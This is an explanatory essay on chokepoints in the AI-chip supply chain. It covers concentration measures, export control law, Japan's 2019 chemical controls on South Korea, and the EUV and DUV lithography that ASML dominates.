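# Chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain and why export controls target them

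## How AI chips are made and what turns one step into a chokepoint

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do the calculations for training and running artificial intelligence models. No country makes these chips alone, and the supply chains for advanced chips have more than 1,000 steps, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Buyers can choose among suppliers at many of these steps, but at a few, one firm or one country supplies nearly everyone. A government with authority over that supplier can decide who gets the product.

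A step in the supply chain is a chokepoint when buyers cannot do without it or soon replace it, and one firm, country or small coalition can cut off access to it. Governments cut off access mostly through export controls, which are rules that forbid companies to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The United States uses these controls to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. China uses them to limit sales of metals that it refines for most of the world, and Japan used them against South Korean chipmakers in 2019.

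### From design software to the data centre

Work on an accelerator starts at a design company such as Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, which pays others to manufacture its chips. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to convert a description of what the chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Three vendors hold 74 per cent of the market for design software, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), in which an economist at the State University of New York measures concentration along the whole AI supply chain. Chip designers also license finished blocks of circuitry, called design IP, from firms in the United States, Britain and Israel.

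The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Suppliers in Japan, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea turn each layer of the layout into a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern the foundry will print. The foundry also buys wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. Five firms make 90 per cent of these wafers.

Inside the factory, or fab, machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and use light to project the photomask's pattern onto it, a process called lithography. Other machines then etch material away, deposit new films, implant charged atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and check the result for defects. The fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes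 EUV machines, while US and Japanese firms are strong in most of the other equipment. Five companies make 70 per cent of all fab equipment sales.

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing, or node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and usually more efficient chips. Akimitsu reports that Taiwan, home of the foundry TSMC, makes 92 per cent of logic chips (those that calculate rather than store data) at the most advanced nodes. That figure comes from a 2021 report and may be out of date.

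An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so they can feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the entire HBM market. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one dense unit. TSMC does about 90 per cent of this work, using a process it calls CoWoS.

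The packaged accelerators, about 86 per cent of which come from Nvidia, go into servers in data centres. Three cloud companies hold 63 per cent of the market for rented computing infrastructure. Electricity also limits data centres, but not because a few suppliers dominate the market. A typical new US power plant waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid.

At the other end of the chain are refined materials such as gallium, silicon metal and tungsten, most of which come from China.

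The semiconductor supply chain has many branches. Different companies make the software, machines, wafers and memory in parallel, and these come together at the fab or the packaging plant. A fab that has every machine except the right lithography tool cannot print the chip. Khan expects that Chinese fabs without lithography tools for a given node would not buy the other equipment for that production line.

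### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu puts the steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. To calculate it, take each supplier's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000, and US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The three HBM suppliers have shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent, which gives 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. A market of about 2.4 equal-sized suppliers would have the same score (10,000 ÷ 4,174). Because shares are squared, large ones count disproportionately. China's 99 per cent of primary gallium production contributes about 9,801, and the remaining 1 per cent can add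 at most one point. (Akimitsu's value is 9,804, because the unrounded share is slightly higher.)

The table lists the values Akimitsu reports as of July 2026, ordered from the finished service back towards raw materials. Some steps have only a leading share.

| Stage | Market or step | Leading share | Counted by | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | Firm | about 1,150 |
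| Cloud | Computing infrastructure | 63% (top three) | Firm | 1,410 |
| Chips | AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | Firm | not given |
| Chips | Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | Firm | 8,100 |
| Chips | High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest firm) | Firm | 4,174 |
| Chips | Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | Country | not given |
| Chips | EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | Firm | about 10,000 |
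| Chips | Fab equipment, all types | 70% (top five) | Firm | not given |
| Chips | Silicon wafers | 90% (top five) | Firm | not given |
| Chips | Design software | 74% (top three) | Firm | 2,030 |
| Minerals | Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | Country | 6,241 |
| Minerals | Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | Country | 8,100 |
| Minerals | Graphite processing | 93% (China) | Country | 8,649 |
| Minerals | Gallium production | 99% (China) | Country | 9,804 |

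Several of these scores add no information to the share beside them. Packaging and rare-earth processing both score 8,100 because that is the square of their 90% share. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu omits the squares of their shares, so the score is a lower bound.

Concentration peaks at certain difficult processing steps, which can occur anywhere along the chain. This fits the evidence better than Akimitsu's central claim that concentration rises upstream, from the AI service towards the raw materials. The two ends of the chain do support that claim, since AI models and cloud computing fall below the 1,800 line and every refined mineral in the table is far above it. But concentration does not rise steadily between them. EUV lithography, in the middle of the chain, has the highest value of all, and cobalt refining, much further upstream, scores well below it. Wafer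 making comes before packaging but may well be less concentrated. If the five wafer makers split their 90 per cent share equally, they would score only 1,620, though the true figure must be higher because their shares are unequal. Copper mining, at 1,206, is less concentrated than cloud computing. Among the minerals the direction reverses, since Akimitsu finds refining more concentrated than mining, and mining more concentrated than the ore in the ground.

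Switching from firms to countries also exaggerates the gradient. Adding two suppliers' shares together before squaring always gives a larger number than squaring each share and adding the results, so a score by country can never be lower than a score by firm. HBM scores 4,174 by firm but would score above 6,500 by country, because two of its three suppliers are South Korean.

### Four tests for a chokepoint

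The score also doesn't measure how easily buyers could replace a supplier. In January 2020 the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China. A 75 per cent share gives a score of at least 5,625, higher than HBM's. Yet when China curbed exports during the Covid-19 pandemic, the shortage passed within months, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Fishman (2026), a specialist in economic sanctions at the Council on Foreign Relations, uses the episode as an example of a false chokepoint in the essay *How to Fight an Economic War*.

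Akimitsu acknowledges the problem but argues that each market in the paper is a narrow physical step with few or no ready substitutes, so a high index reflects a real bottleneck. That may be right for EUV machines or gallium. But whether a step has ready substitutes is a judgement about the technology that someone has to make separately for every step, and the index can't be used to confirm it.

Fishman proposes three marks of a true chokepoint: a country or a group of close allies has a near monopoly, substitutes are unavailable in the short term, and the controller can inflict much more pain than it suffers. The cases in the following sections call for a slightly finer division, into four tests:

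1. Buyers have no substitute that does the same job.
2. A new supplier would need years to replicate the step.
3. The suppliers are within one government's legal reach, or within that of a few governments acting together.
4. Closing the step costs the target more than it costs the controller.

Masks failed as a chokepoint because their production is easy to replicate, requiring little capital and no rare skill. By contrast, a rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production, according to Fishman's figures. A government that wants to slow a rival's industry for a decade depends on the rival still having no substitute in five years.

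The difference between concentration by firm and by country matters most for legal reach, as design software shows. The market's concentration index by firm is 2,030, equivalent to about five equal competitors and only just above the threshold for high concentration. A chip designer unhappy with one vendor can go to another, but it has almost no choice of country. Khan names the United States as the only leader in design software, and a customer that loses its American licence loses access to all the main vendors at once. Siemens EDA, one of the three largest, belongs to a German group, but it grew out of an American company and still does much of its work in the United States. Washington has used this position. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay, Farrell and Newman report that the American vendors Synopsys and Cadence could sell to China again after the Trump administration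 traded concessions on chip controls for an easing of Chinese restrictions on rare earths. Akimitsu finds a still wider gap among developers of frontier AI models, with an index near 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country.

Fishman's counter-example on the balance of costs is American tariffs on Canada. Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States and cannot redirect them quickly. But the United States also depends on Canadian goods, which made the tariffs less effective. One estimate puts the cost of a 25 per cent tariff at about $700 per American household, and Washington ended up exempting most Canadian goods.

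Many of the inputs to a chip are so cheap that the balance tips the other way. Akimitsu sets out the reasoning with an input's cost share, θ, the fraction of a product's unit cost that goes on that input:

θ = (price of the input × quantity used per unit) ÷ unit cost of the product

If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. If the input's price rises to k times its original level and the maker keeps using the same quantity, unit cost rises by a fraction θ × (k − 1) of its original level.

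Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, including $1 for a metal. If the metal's price rises fivefold, the chip costs $10,004, an increase of 0.04 per cent that no customer would notice. But if the factory cannot get the metal, it makes no chips and loses the full value of its output.

The main risk with a cheap input is therefore that it might not arrive, and its price is a poor guide to its importance. A government that wants leverage restricts the quantity of such a material because taxing it would achieve little. An input that costs customers almost nothing also earns its exporters little, so they give up little by withholding it. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut US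 output by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. The estimate is less certain than the recorded export revenue because it depends on assumptions about how fast manufacturers adapt, but even a tenth of the estimated loss would far exceed that revenue.

The cost-share argument has limits. It assumes that the factory has no stockpile and cannot use less of the material. An embargo on a cheap material also gives smugglers and new refineries a strong incentive to supply it, because buyers who can easily absorb a fivefold price rise will pay it. For expensive items such as lithography machines and accelerators, price matters to buyers as usual, and the controlling country loses substantial revenue when it stops selling them.

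### How governments come to hold these positions

The standard account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). In their account, a newcomer to a network tends to connect to the members that already have the most connections, because those offer the most partners, the lowest costs or the best information. Over time, a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, without foreign policy in mind. Individual users then find it very hard to leave, because a rival hub is of little use until many others move to it too.

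A state with authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can monitor what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Their comparison of two networks shows that jurisdiction alone is not enough. The United States and its allies could both collect information from SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system banks use to arrange payments, and cut whole countries off from it. On the internet, where many hubs are American, the United States could collect information but had no legal mechanism for excluding another state. When the hubs are in several countries, the governments have to act together.

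The theory challenged an older, liberal view of trade developed by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that interdependence makes countries vulnerable to each other and that lopsided positions even out as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves over the short to medium term, though they accept that networks may change in the longer run. Much of the disagreement is about how many years a dominant position lasts, which is also the question behind the replication test for each chokepoint.

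Applying the theory to chips takes some care, because Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet in detail and mention supply chains only as an area where anecdotes suggest the same pattern. They expressly exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. A bank stays on SWIFT because every other bank uses it, while a chipmaker stays with ASML because no one else can build the machine. A determined government can use money and engineers to try to develop an alternative machine, without having to persuade thousands of other users to switch at once. Chip chokepoints may therefore be easier to escape than financial ones, given enough time.

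Chip controls can also differ in purpose. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the concept as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Some chip controls are used for bargaining. Others aim to weaken a rival whether or not it concedes anything, and Fishman places American controls on chips for China in that group. A government that wants to deter an opponent does best to let the opponent's dependence grow and hold the threat in reserve, while one that wants to weaken an opponent has to cut off its supply early.

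### How an export control works

The United States has the institutions for chips that it lacked for the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to work through these regulations in order.

According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some goods made entirely abroad. Whether the exporter of a covered item needs a licence depends on how the regulations classify the item, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If a licence is necessary, BIS judges the application under a stated policy, and the choice of policy can matter as much as the rule itself. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal. Khan observed in 2021 that officials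 reviewing chip equipment case by case usually approved the applications, so the controls had little effect.

Some controls apply to particular customers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. The licence requirement applies when a listed organisation is the buyer, the end user or an intermediary such as a freight forwarder, and BIS says the review policy is most commonly a presumption of denial. The list is narrower than a full embargo, so American companies may still deal with a listed organisation in items that the regulations do not cover, although BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) advise them to treat any such transaction as a red flag.

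Two further rules extend American control to goods made in other countries. Under the de minimis rule, the regulations apply to a foreign product if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a short list of heavily sanctioned countries. For most destinations, a hypothetical $10 million foreign machine would be exempt from the rule with $2 million of controlled US parts but covered with $3 million. BIS has removed the threshold for certain chipmaking tools bound for China or another country under a US arms embargo. Subject to some exemptions, the regulations apply to these tools if they contain even one US-origin chip of a listed type, whatever the chip is worth.

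The foreign direct product rule applies to items based on how they were made, regardless of their American content. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made good falls under US control if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. A processor fabricated in Taiwan may contain no American parts and still fall under the rule because the foundry used American machines. In August 2020 BIS linked a version of the rule to the Entity List, so a foreign-made item can need a licence because of who will receive it.

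Few advanced fabs can operate without American tools or design software, so this rule lets the United States use its control over tools to restrict chips that never enter the country. That power is a legal claim that depends on foreign companies obeying, which they do largely because they need further supplies from the United States. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) also runs a licensing system, and in 2025 it announced similar rules for foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths.

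### Khan's case for controlling the tools

In a 2021 report, published before the United States adopted its broadest export controls, Khan argued that controls should target chip chokepoints. China was then spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies for its chip industry. Of an initial $12.7 billion, 65 per cent went to fabs, 17 per cent to chip designers, and only 8 per cent to makers of equipment and materials. China was therefore paying to build factories that it would have to fill with foreign machines. Khan proposed that the United States and its allies refuse to supply those machines. China would then have to keep importing advanced chips, and the countries that made them could block sales for weapons or surveillance while allowing sales for peaceful commercial uses.

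That reasoning favors controlling tools over controlling chips. Khan's preferred targets were EUV machines and the previous generation of lithography, immersion DUV, because each serves a known range of nodes and regulators can specify it precisely. Photoresists were another candidate because fabs use them up continuously, so a ban would also affect factories already running. Controls on design software and IP were a fallback in case the allies would not agree to control tools.

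A government choosing a threshold for export controls faces a trade-off, because the controls that hurt the target most also cost its own industry the most sales. Khan estimated that a ban on equipment for 28 nanometres and below would limit new Chinese fabs to chips about 13 times as costly to use as the best then available, and would affect a Chinese equipment market projected at $7.5 billion for 2021. For a ban at 16 nanometres and below, the figures were about 5 times and $1.1 billion. At 5 nanometres, equipment makers would lose no sales because China had no such fabs, but China could still make chips less than twice as costly to use as the best. Khan judged the 28 and 16 nanometre thresholds the most sustainable.

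The plan depended on China's spending priorities staying roughly the same, and a ban gives China a reason to change them. Khan warned that controls on lithography alone might lead Beijing to put billions of dollars a year into that one technology, and suggested controlling other chipmaking tools at the same time so that China would have to replace them all at once. Fishman argues that a target begins to adapt as soon as the first restriction appears, so a government that tightens its rules step by step tends to get less from each step.

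Khan attached strict conditions to the proposal. Governments should apply a presumption of denial to licence applications from Chinese fabs. They should control an item only if China could not make it for itself and every country that produced it took part. If some of those countries stayed out, a customer refused by an American firm would buy from a Japanese or Dutch one instead.

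## Japan's 2019 controls on chemicals for South Korean chipmakers

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that its companies would need an individual licence for every sale of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist or fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory chipmakers, depended on Japan for these chemicals. Japan acted alone. The dispute ended in 2023, so the results of these controls are easier to judge than those of controls still in force.

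Until then, a Japanese exporter could ship repeatedly under one bulk licence. The new rule took effect on 4 July and also covered technology related to the chemicals, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019). Applications now went to the head office of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) instead of a local office. For each contract, the exporter had to identify the end user and describe the product in detail. The rule applied only to grades on Japan's control list, as CISTEC's *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft* points out. (CISTEC is a Japanese centre for information on export controls.)

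### What the chemicals do and why purity matters

Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to strip layers from wafers (etching) and to clean them. The crude chemical is fairly simple to make by reacting the mineral fluorspar with sulphuric acid. But it can contain arsenic, phosphorus and silicon, and even traces of other elements can change how a chip conducts or stop it working. Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*, a paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission, explain that Japan's advantage lies in purification. Japanese firms buy crude hydrogen fluoride from China and refine it. Japan makes less than 5 per cent of the world's hydrogen fluoride but, according to Japanese media, 70 per cent of the kind used for etching chips.

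Photoresist is harder to replace because suppliers tailor it to each customer's process. A chipmaker tests samples, asks for changes over weeks or months, and then spends several more months proving that the resist works at full scale. It has to repeat all of this if it switches supplier, even when the new formula is nominally the same. Resists for EUV lithography have the tightest tolerances. By 2019 DuPont and a subsidiary of the German company Merck had given up developing them, and Goodman and colleagues estimated that such firms would need several years to return. Japan made about 90 per cent of all photoresist.

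Fluorinated polyimide is a strong, heat-resistant plastic that manufacturers use mainly in flexible displays and printed circuits, so it mattered less to memory chipmakers.

When Japan announced the controls, it supplied 44 per cent of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports and 92 per cent of its photoresist imports, according to trade association figures in The Asia Business Daily. The association put Japan's share of polyimide imports at 93.7 per cent, but Japan's share of the broader customs categories that include polyimide ranged from 21 to 85 per cent. Customs codes do not separate the controlled grades from ordinary ones, so trade data cannot show exactly how much of the controlled polyimide and EUV resist came from Japan.

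### A court ruling and a security complaint

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan objected that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. Many analysts saw the chemical controls as retaliation.

Japan gave security reasons for the controls. METI said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the chemicals, and hydrogen fluoride can be used to make chemical weapons. The Japan Institute of International Affairs pointed to a lapse in talks between the two governments on export controls. METI's timeline gives mixed support to the explanation based on lapsed talks. The talks resumed on 16 December 2019, and four days later Japan relaxed the licensing of some photoresist. But after another round in March 2020, the hydrogen fluoride controls stayed in place for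 three more years.

In August 2019 Japan also removed South Korea from its "white list" of 27 countries with simpler export procedures. South Korea took Japan off its own list, announced it would end an agreement to share military intelligence, and in September complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The case would have tested a rule that lets WTO members restrict trade to protect their "essential security interests". In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel had ruled in April 2019 that members may largely judge those interests for themselves if they act in good faith. Koo, a public administration scholar at Seoul National University, argues in *Securitizing high-technology industries* that Japan would have struggled to make its case because armed conflict with South Korea was so unlikely, though it might still have won. South Korea withdrew the complaint in 2023 before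 any ruling.

### Two chemicals, two outcomes

*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) compared Korean customs records for the 18 months before the announcement with those for the 18 months from July 2019. Import values in the table are indexed to the monthly average before the controls (100). The photoresist shares exclude imports from Belgium.

| Chemical | Japan's share of imports, before | Japan's share, after | Value from Japan, July 2019 | Value from Japan, 18 months after |
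|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 10.9% | 17 | 12 |
| Photoresist | 93.6% | 93.8% | 192 | 110 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 39.9% | 109 | 83 |

Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell at once, dropping 83.7 per cent by volume between June and July to 479 tons, according to finance ministry data in The Japan Times (2019). In August the value of these exports rounded to zero.

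General trade conditions do not explain the drop. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared these exports with Japan's sales of the same chemical to other countries and of similar chemicals to South Korea. They estimated that exports in the third quarter of 2019 were 96.8 per cent below the level implied by the comparison (a log effect of −3.440, where e^−3.440 ≈ 0.032).

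For at least four months, Japan's licensing system worked much like a ban on liquid hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports* reports that officials delayed approvals by demanding paperwork designed for countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Stella Chemifa and Morita Chemical divide the world market for the high-purity product. Stella Chemifa received its first approval in November 2019, and Morita Chemical waited until about January 2020. Kim therefore understates what happened in writing that Japan never enforced any export restriction in practice.

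South Korean chipmakers got through the controls partly by finding other suppliers. China's share of hydrogen fluoride imports rose by 20 percentage points and Taiwan's by 10. But the value of imports from China fell by about 35 per cent, and China's share grew only because total imports fell faster. Kim's figures imply that the total fell by roughly half. Japan's sales fell to 12 per cent of their earlier value, which took them from 42.8 per cent of the old total to about 5 per cent of it, and those remaining sales made up 10.9 per cent of the new total.

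Stockpiles could have covered some of the gap for a while, but probably not for 18 months. Domestic production more likely filled much of the gap. Samsung and SK Hynix had asked Foosung, a Korean producer, to increase output while they tested replacements. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) finds that listed Korean firms able to make the controlled materials expanded their production capacity and sold more.

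South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan averaged $25 million a month in 2018 and jumped to $45 million in July 2019 as buyers stocked up. They then fell by two-thirds for about six months, but were back to normal a year after Japan announced the controls. Samsung asked its vendors to hold three months' supply. Buyers could not have stockpiled much more, because photoresist keeps for only three to six months.

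Most of the photoresist South Korea bought from Japan was never controlled. The new licences covered mainly EUV resist, which made up less than 1 per cent of the customs category by weight. Its share by value was larger, because it costs about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, against an average of about $150 for the photoresist South Korea bought from Japan in 2018. Even so, stable photoresist imports are weak evidence that EUV resist was getting through.

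Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of imports from Belgium rose by 947.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2019, mostly because the price per kilogram went up. That fits press reports that Samsung had started buying EUV resist from a Belgian joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the research centre imec. Samsung bought enough for six to ten months.

Makioka and Zhang count Samsung's purchases of photoresist from Belgium as successful substitution, while Kim argues that Belgium served as a detour for Japanese supplies. Kim has the better case, because the Belgian supplier was Japanese-owned and Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. Samsung avoided the licensing delays but still relied on Japanese technology, and Japan could probably have cut off this supply by controlling its exports to Belgium.

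### Why buyers hoarded one chemical and replaced another

Kim explains the difference with a model of a manufacturer that can buy from Japan or elsewhere. Fear of a refused licence encourages it to stockpile Japanese goods, while extra paperwork makes those goods more expensive and encourages it to switch. Leaving stockpiles aside, if the cost of buying from Japan rises to c times its old level, the ratio of Japanese to other purchases changes by this factor:

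c^−ρ

Here ρ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers switch. For hydrogen fluoride, Kim uses a cost increase of 20 per cent and an elasticity of 5.12, so the ratio falls to 1.20^−5.12, or 39 per cent of its old level. For photoresist, with a cost increase of 8 per cent and an elasticity of 2.16, the ratio falls only to 85 per cent.

These inputs are rough. Kim infers the cost increases from a 2012 trade agreement between South Korea and the United States, which lowered barriers, and takes the elasticities from trade data for 1990–2001. But the pattern holds when all three chemicals have the same values, so Japan's initial share appears to be the main influence. A buyer that gets nearly everything from Japan can't turn to another supplier if Japan refuses, so it hoards. The model also assumes that Japan approves every shipment, but the long delays for liquid hydrogen fluoride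 suggest that some of the switching attributed to higher costs was forced.

### What the dispute cost each side

A halt in the chemical trade could have cost South Korea far more in exports than Japan. Goodman and colleagues calculated that South Korea imported $33.6 million of the chemicals from Japan in an average month and exported $8.4 billion of chips and display parts. If the trade had stopped and halted South Korean production, South Korea would have lost about 250 times as much in exports as Japan. These figures are upper limits, and no loss close to that size occurred. Makioka and Zhang find a dip in the quantity of Korean chip exports at the end of 2019 but cannot separate it from a slump in demand for memory. Neither they nor Kim reports that a production line stopped.

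South Korea's larger expense was reducing its dependence. The government picked 100 materials, parts and types of equipment to secure within five years, later raised the number to 150, and budgeted 7.1 trillion won (about $5.4 billion) for 2020 to 2022. Koo judges the programme harshly. The number of companies in the supported sectors whose profits did not cover their financing costs doubled between 2019 and 2021, although the pandemic may have caused part of that. Baek and colleagues find that subsidies were associated with higher profits but find no evidence that the subsidies increased research and development.

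Japan's direct loss was small but lasting. South Korea's purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell 86 per cent, from $66.9 million in 2018 to $9.38 million in 2020, according to trade association figures reported by Goodman and colleagues and ETNews. Stella Chemifa and Morita were especially exposed, because South Korea accounted for about a third of the market for the high-purity product. Japanese exporters sold some of the chemical elsewhere, since Makioka and Zhang find no significant fall in Japan's total exports of it.

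South Korea's overall imports of Japanese materials, parts and equipment rose from $32.9 billion in 2019 to $39.3 billion in 2021 as the chip industry boomed, but Japan's share of South Korea's imports of these goods fell.

### Normal trade and continued dependence

The leaders of Japan and South Korea met in March 2023, after South Korea had made a conciliatory gesture over the forced-labour claims. The Asia Business Daily reported that Japan then put all three chemicals back under a general licence. South Korea dropped its WTO case, and Japan restored South Korea to the white list that June. Koo sees the timing as a sign that Japan wanted to end its own losses. It could equally mean that the controls had given Japan something to bargain with, and the new government in Seoul may have mattered more than Japan's losses or its bargaining power.

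South Korean chipmakers still depend heavily on foreign suppliers. Domestic firms provide about 30 per cent of the industry's materials, parts and equipment, according to an estimate by Lee Ki-jung reported in *Korea makes world-class memory chips. Can its suppliers catch up?* (Moon, 2026). Lee heads the foundation behind Trinity Fab, a test facility that SK Hynix is building for suppliers inside its new plant. Many public laboratories use 8-inch wafers while the big factories use 12-inch ones, and a machine that works in the laboratory may fail on the production line. Developing equipment and getting a chipmaker's approval can take five to six years. An executive at one Korean toolmaker expects Trinity Fab to save about a year.

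Japanese suppliers have also moved closer to their customers. In September 2026 the resist maker Tokyo Ohka Kogyo completed a 101 billion won ($73.1 million) plant in Pyeongtaek (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*). Japanese export licences do not apply in the same way to goods made and sold inside South Korea, but the plant still relies on a Japanese company's know-how.

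### Which tests predicted the outcome

The tests for substitutes and replication time best predicted the results of the controls. Companies in China, Taiwan and South Korea also produced hydrogen fluoride, and chipmakers shifted most of their purchases away from Japan within months. No supplier independent of Japan was ready to replace Japanese EUV resist, and former competitors needed years to catch up. South Korea therefore bought the resist elsewhere, but still from a Japanese-owned supplier.

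A high market share was a less reliable guide. The South Korean government says imports of Japanese fluorinated polyimide fell effectively to zero because manufacturers developed alternatives such as ultra-thin glass. Koo considers the government's overall account of its success misleading, but if the government is right about polyimide, Japan's 94 per cent share offered little protection once manufacturers could use a different material.

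METI had authority over the exporters of all three chemicals, so legal reach does not explain why the outcomes differed. The balance of costs was the worst predictor. The ratio of 250 to 1 was based on the assumption that Korean factories would run out of chemicals and stop. But the factories found enough hydrogen fluoride to keep running, and Japanese producers lost most of their Korean sales of it.

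## ASML's lithography machines and China's attempt to replace them

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and has almost no competition in the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts ASML's share of the immersion DUV market at 98.7 per cent, with Nikon of Japan supplying the rest. No Chinese chipmaker has ever been able to buy an EUV machine. China is now trying to build both kinds itself, and its progress shows how long a chokepoint can last when a rich and determined country tries to escape it.

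### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tons and costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Inside, a generator releases a stream of tiny drops of molten tin, and a laser fires at them 50,000 times a second. A weak pulse flattens each drop, and a stronger one heats it to about 200,000 degrees Celsius, turning it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off light, and a curved mirror collects the part with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

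Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine keeps the light's path in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. The light travels first to the photomask, which in EUV lithography is also a mirror, with an absorbing material over the areas that should stay dark. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer, where the light changes the photoresist so that a liquid can wash part of it away. The machine prints one small area, moves the wafer and repeats.

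Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and still absorbs about 30 per cent of the light that hits it. After ten reflections, only about 3 per cent remains (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A fab therefore needs a very bright source, since a dim one takes longer to expose each wafer. ASML's source reached 250 watts in 2018, enough to print 125 wafers an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025.

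Immersion DUV machines are simpler than EUV machines. A laser produces their 193-nanometre light directly, glass lenses focus it, and a thin layer of water sits between the last lens and the wafer.

### Why the wavelength matters

A standard formula gives the narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense pattern:

smallest line width = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer, and a wider cone carries finer detail. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but the water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k₁ stands for everything else, such as the photoresist, the design of the mask and the fab's control of its process. For a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25, and 0.3 is a demanding but realistic value. With k₁ = 0.3:

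- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres
- Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

An immersion machine has a numerical aperture four times as large as an EUV machine's, but its light has a wavelength 14 times as long. Better engineering can't overcome this disadvantage, because even with the process factor k1 at its limit of 0.25, an immersion machine prints lines no narrower than 36 nanometres.

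These widths do not match the names of nodes, which stopped describing any real measurement on the chip long ago. The narrowest wires on a 28-nanometre chip are about 45 nanometres wide, so an immersion machine can print them in one exposure. On a 7-nanometre chip they are about 20 nanometres wide, which is too narrow for the machine to print in one exposure.

### Multipatterning and what it costs

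A fab can get round this limit by splitting one layer of the chip between several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. For example, a layer may need parallel lines that repeat every 43 nanometres, but an immersion machine can print them only every 86 nanometres, with 43-nanometre lines and 43-nanometre gaps. The fab therefore splits the lines alternately between two masks. It prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps. The finished lines are about 21 nanometres wide. Four exposures could reduce that to about 11 nanometres, slightly finer than a single EUV exposure allows.

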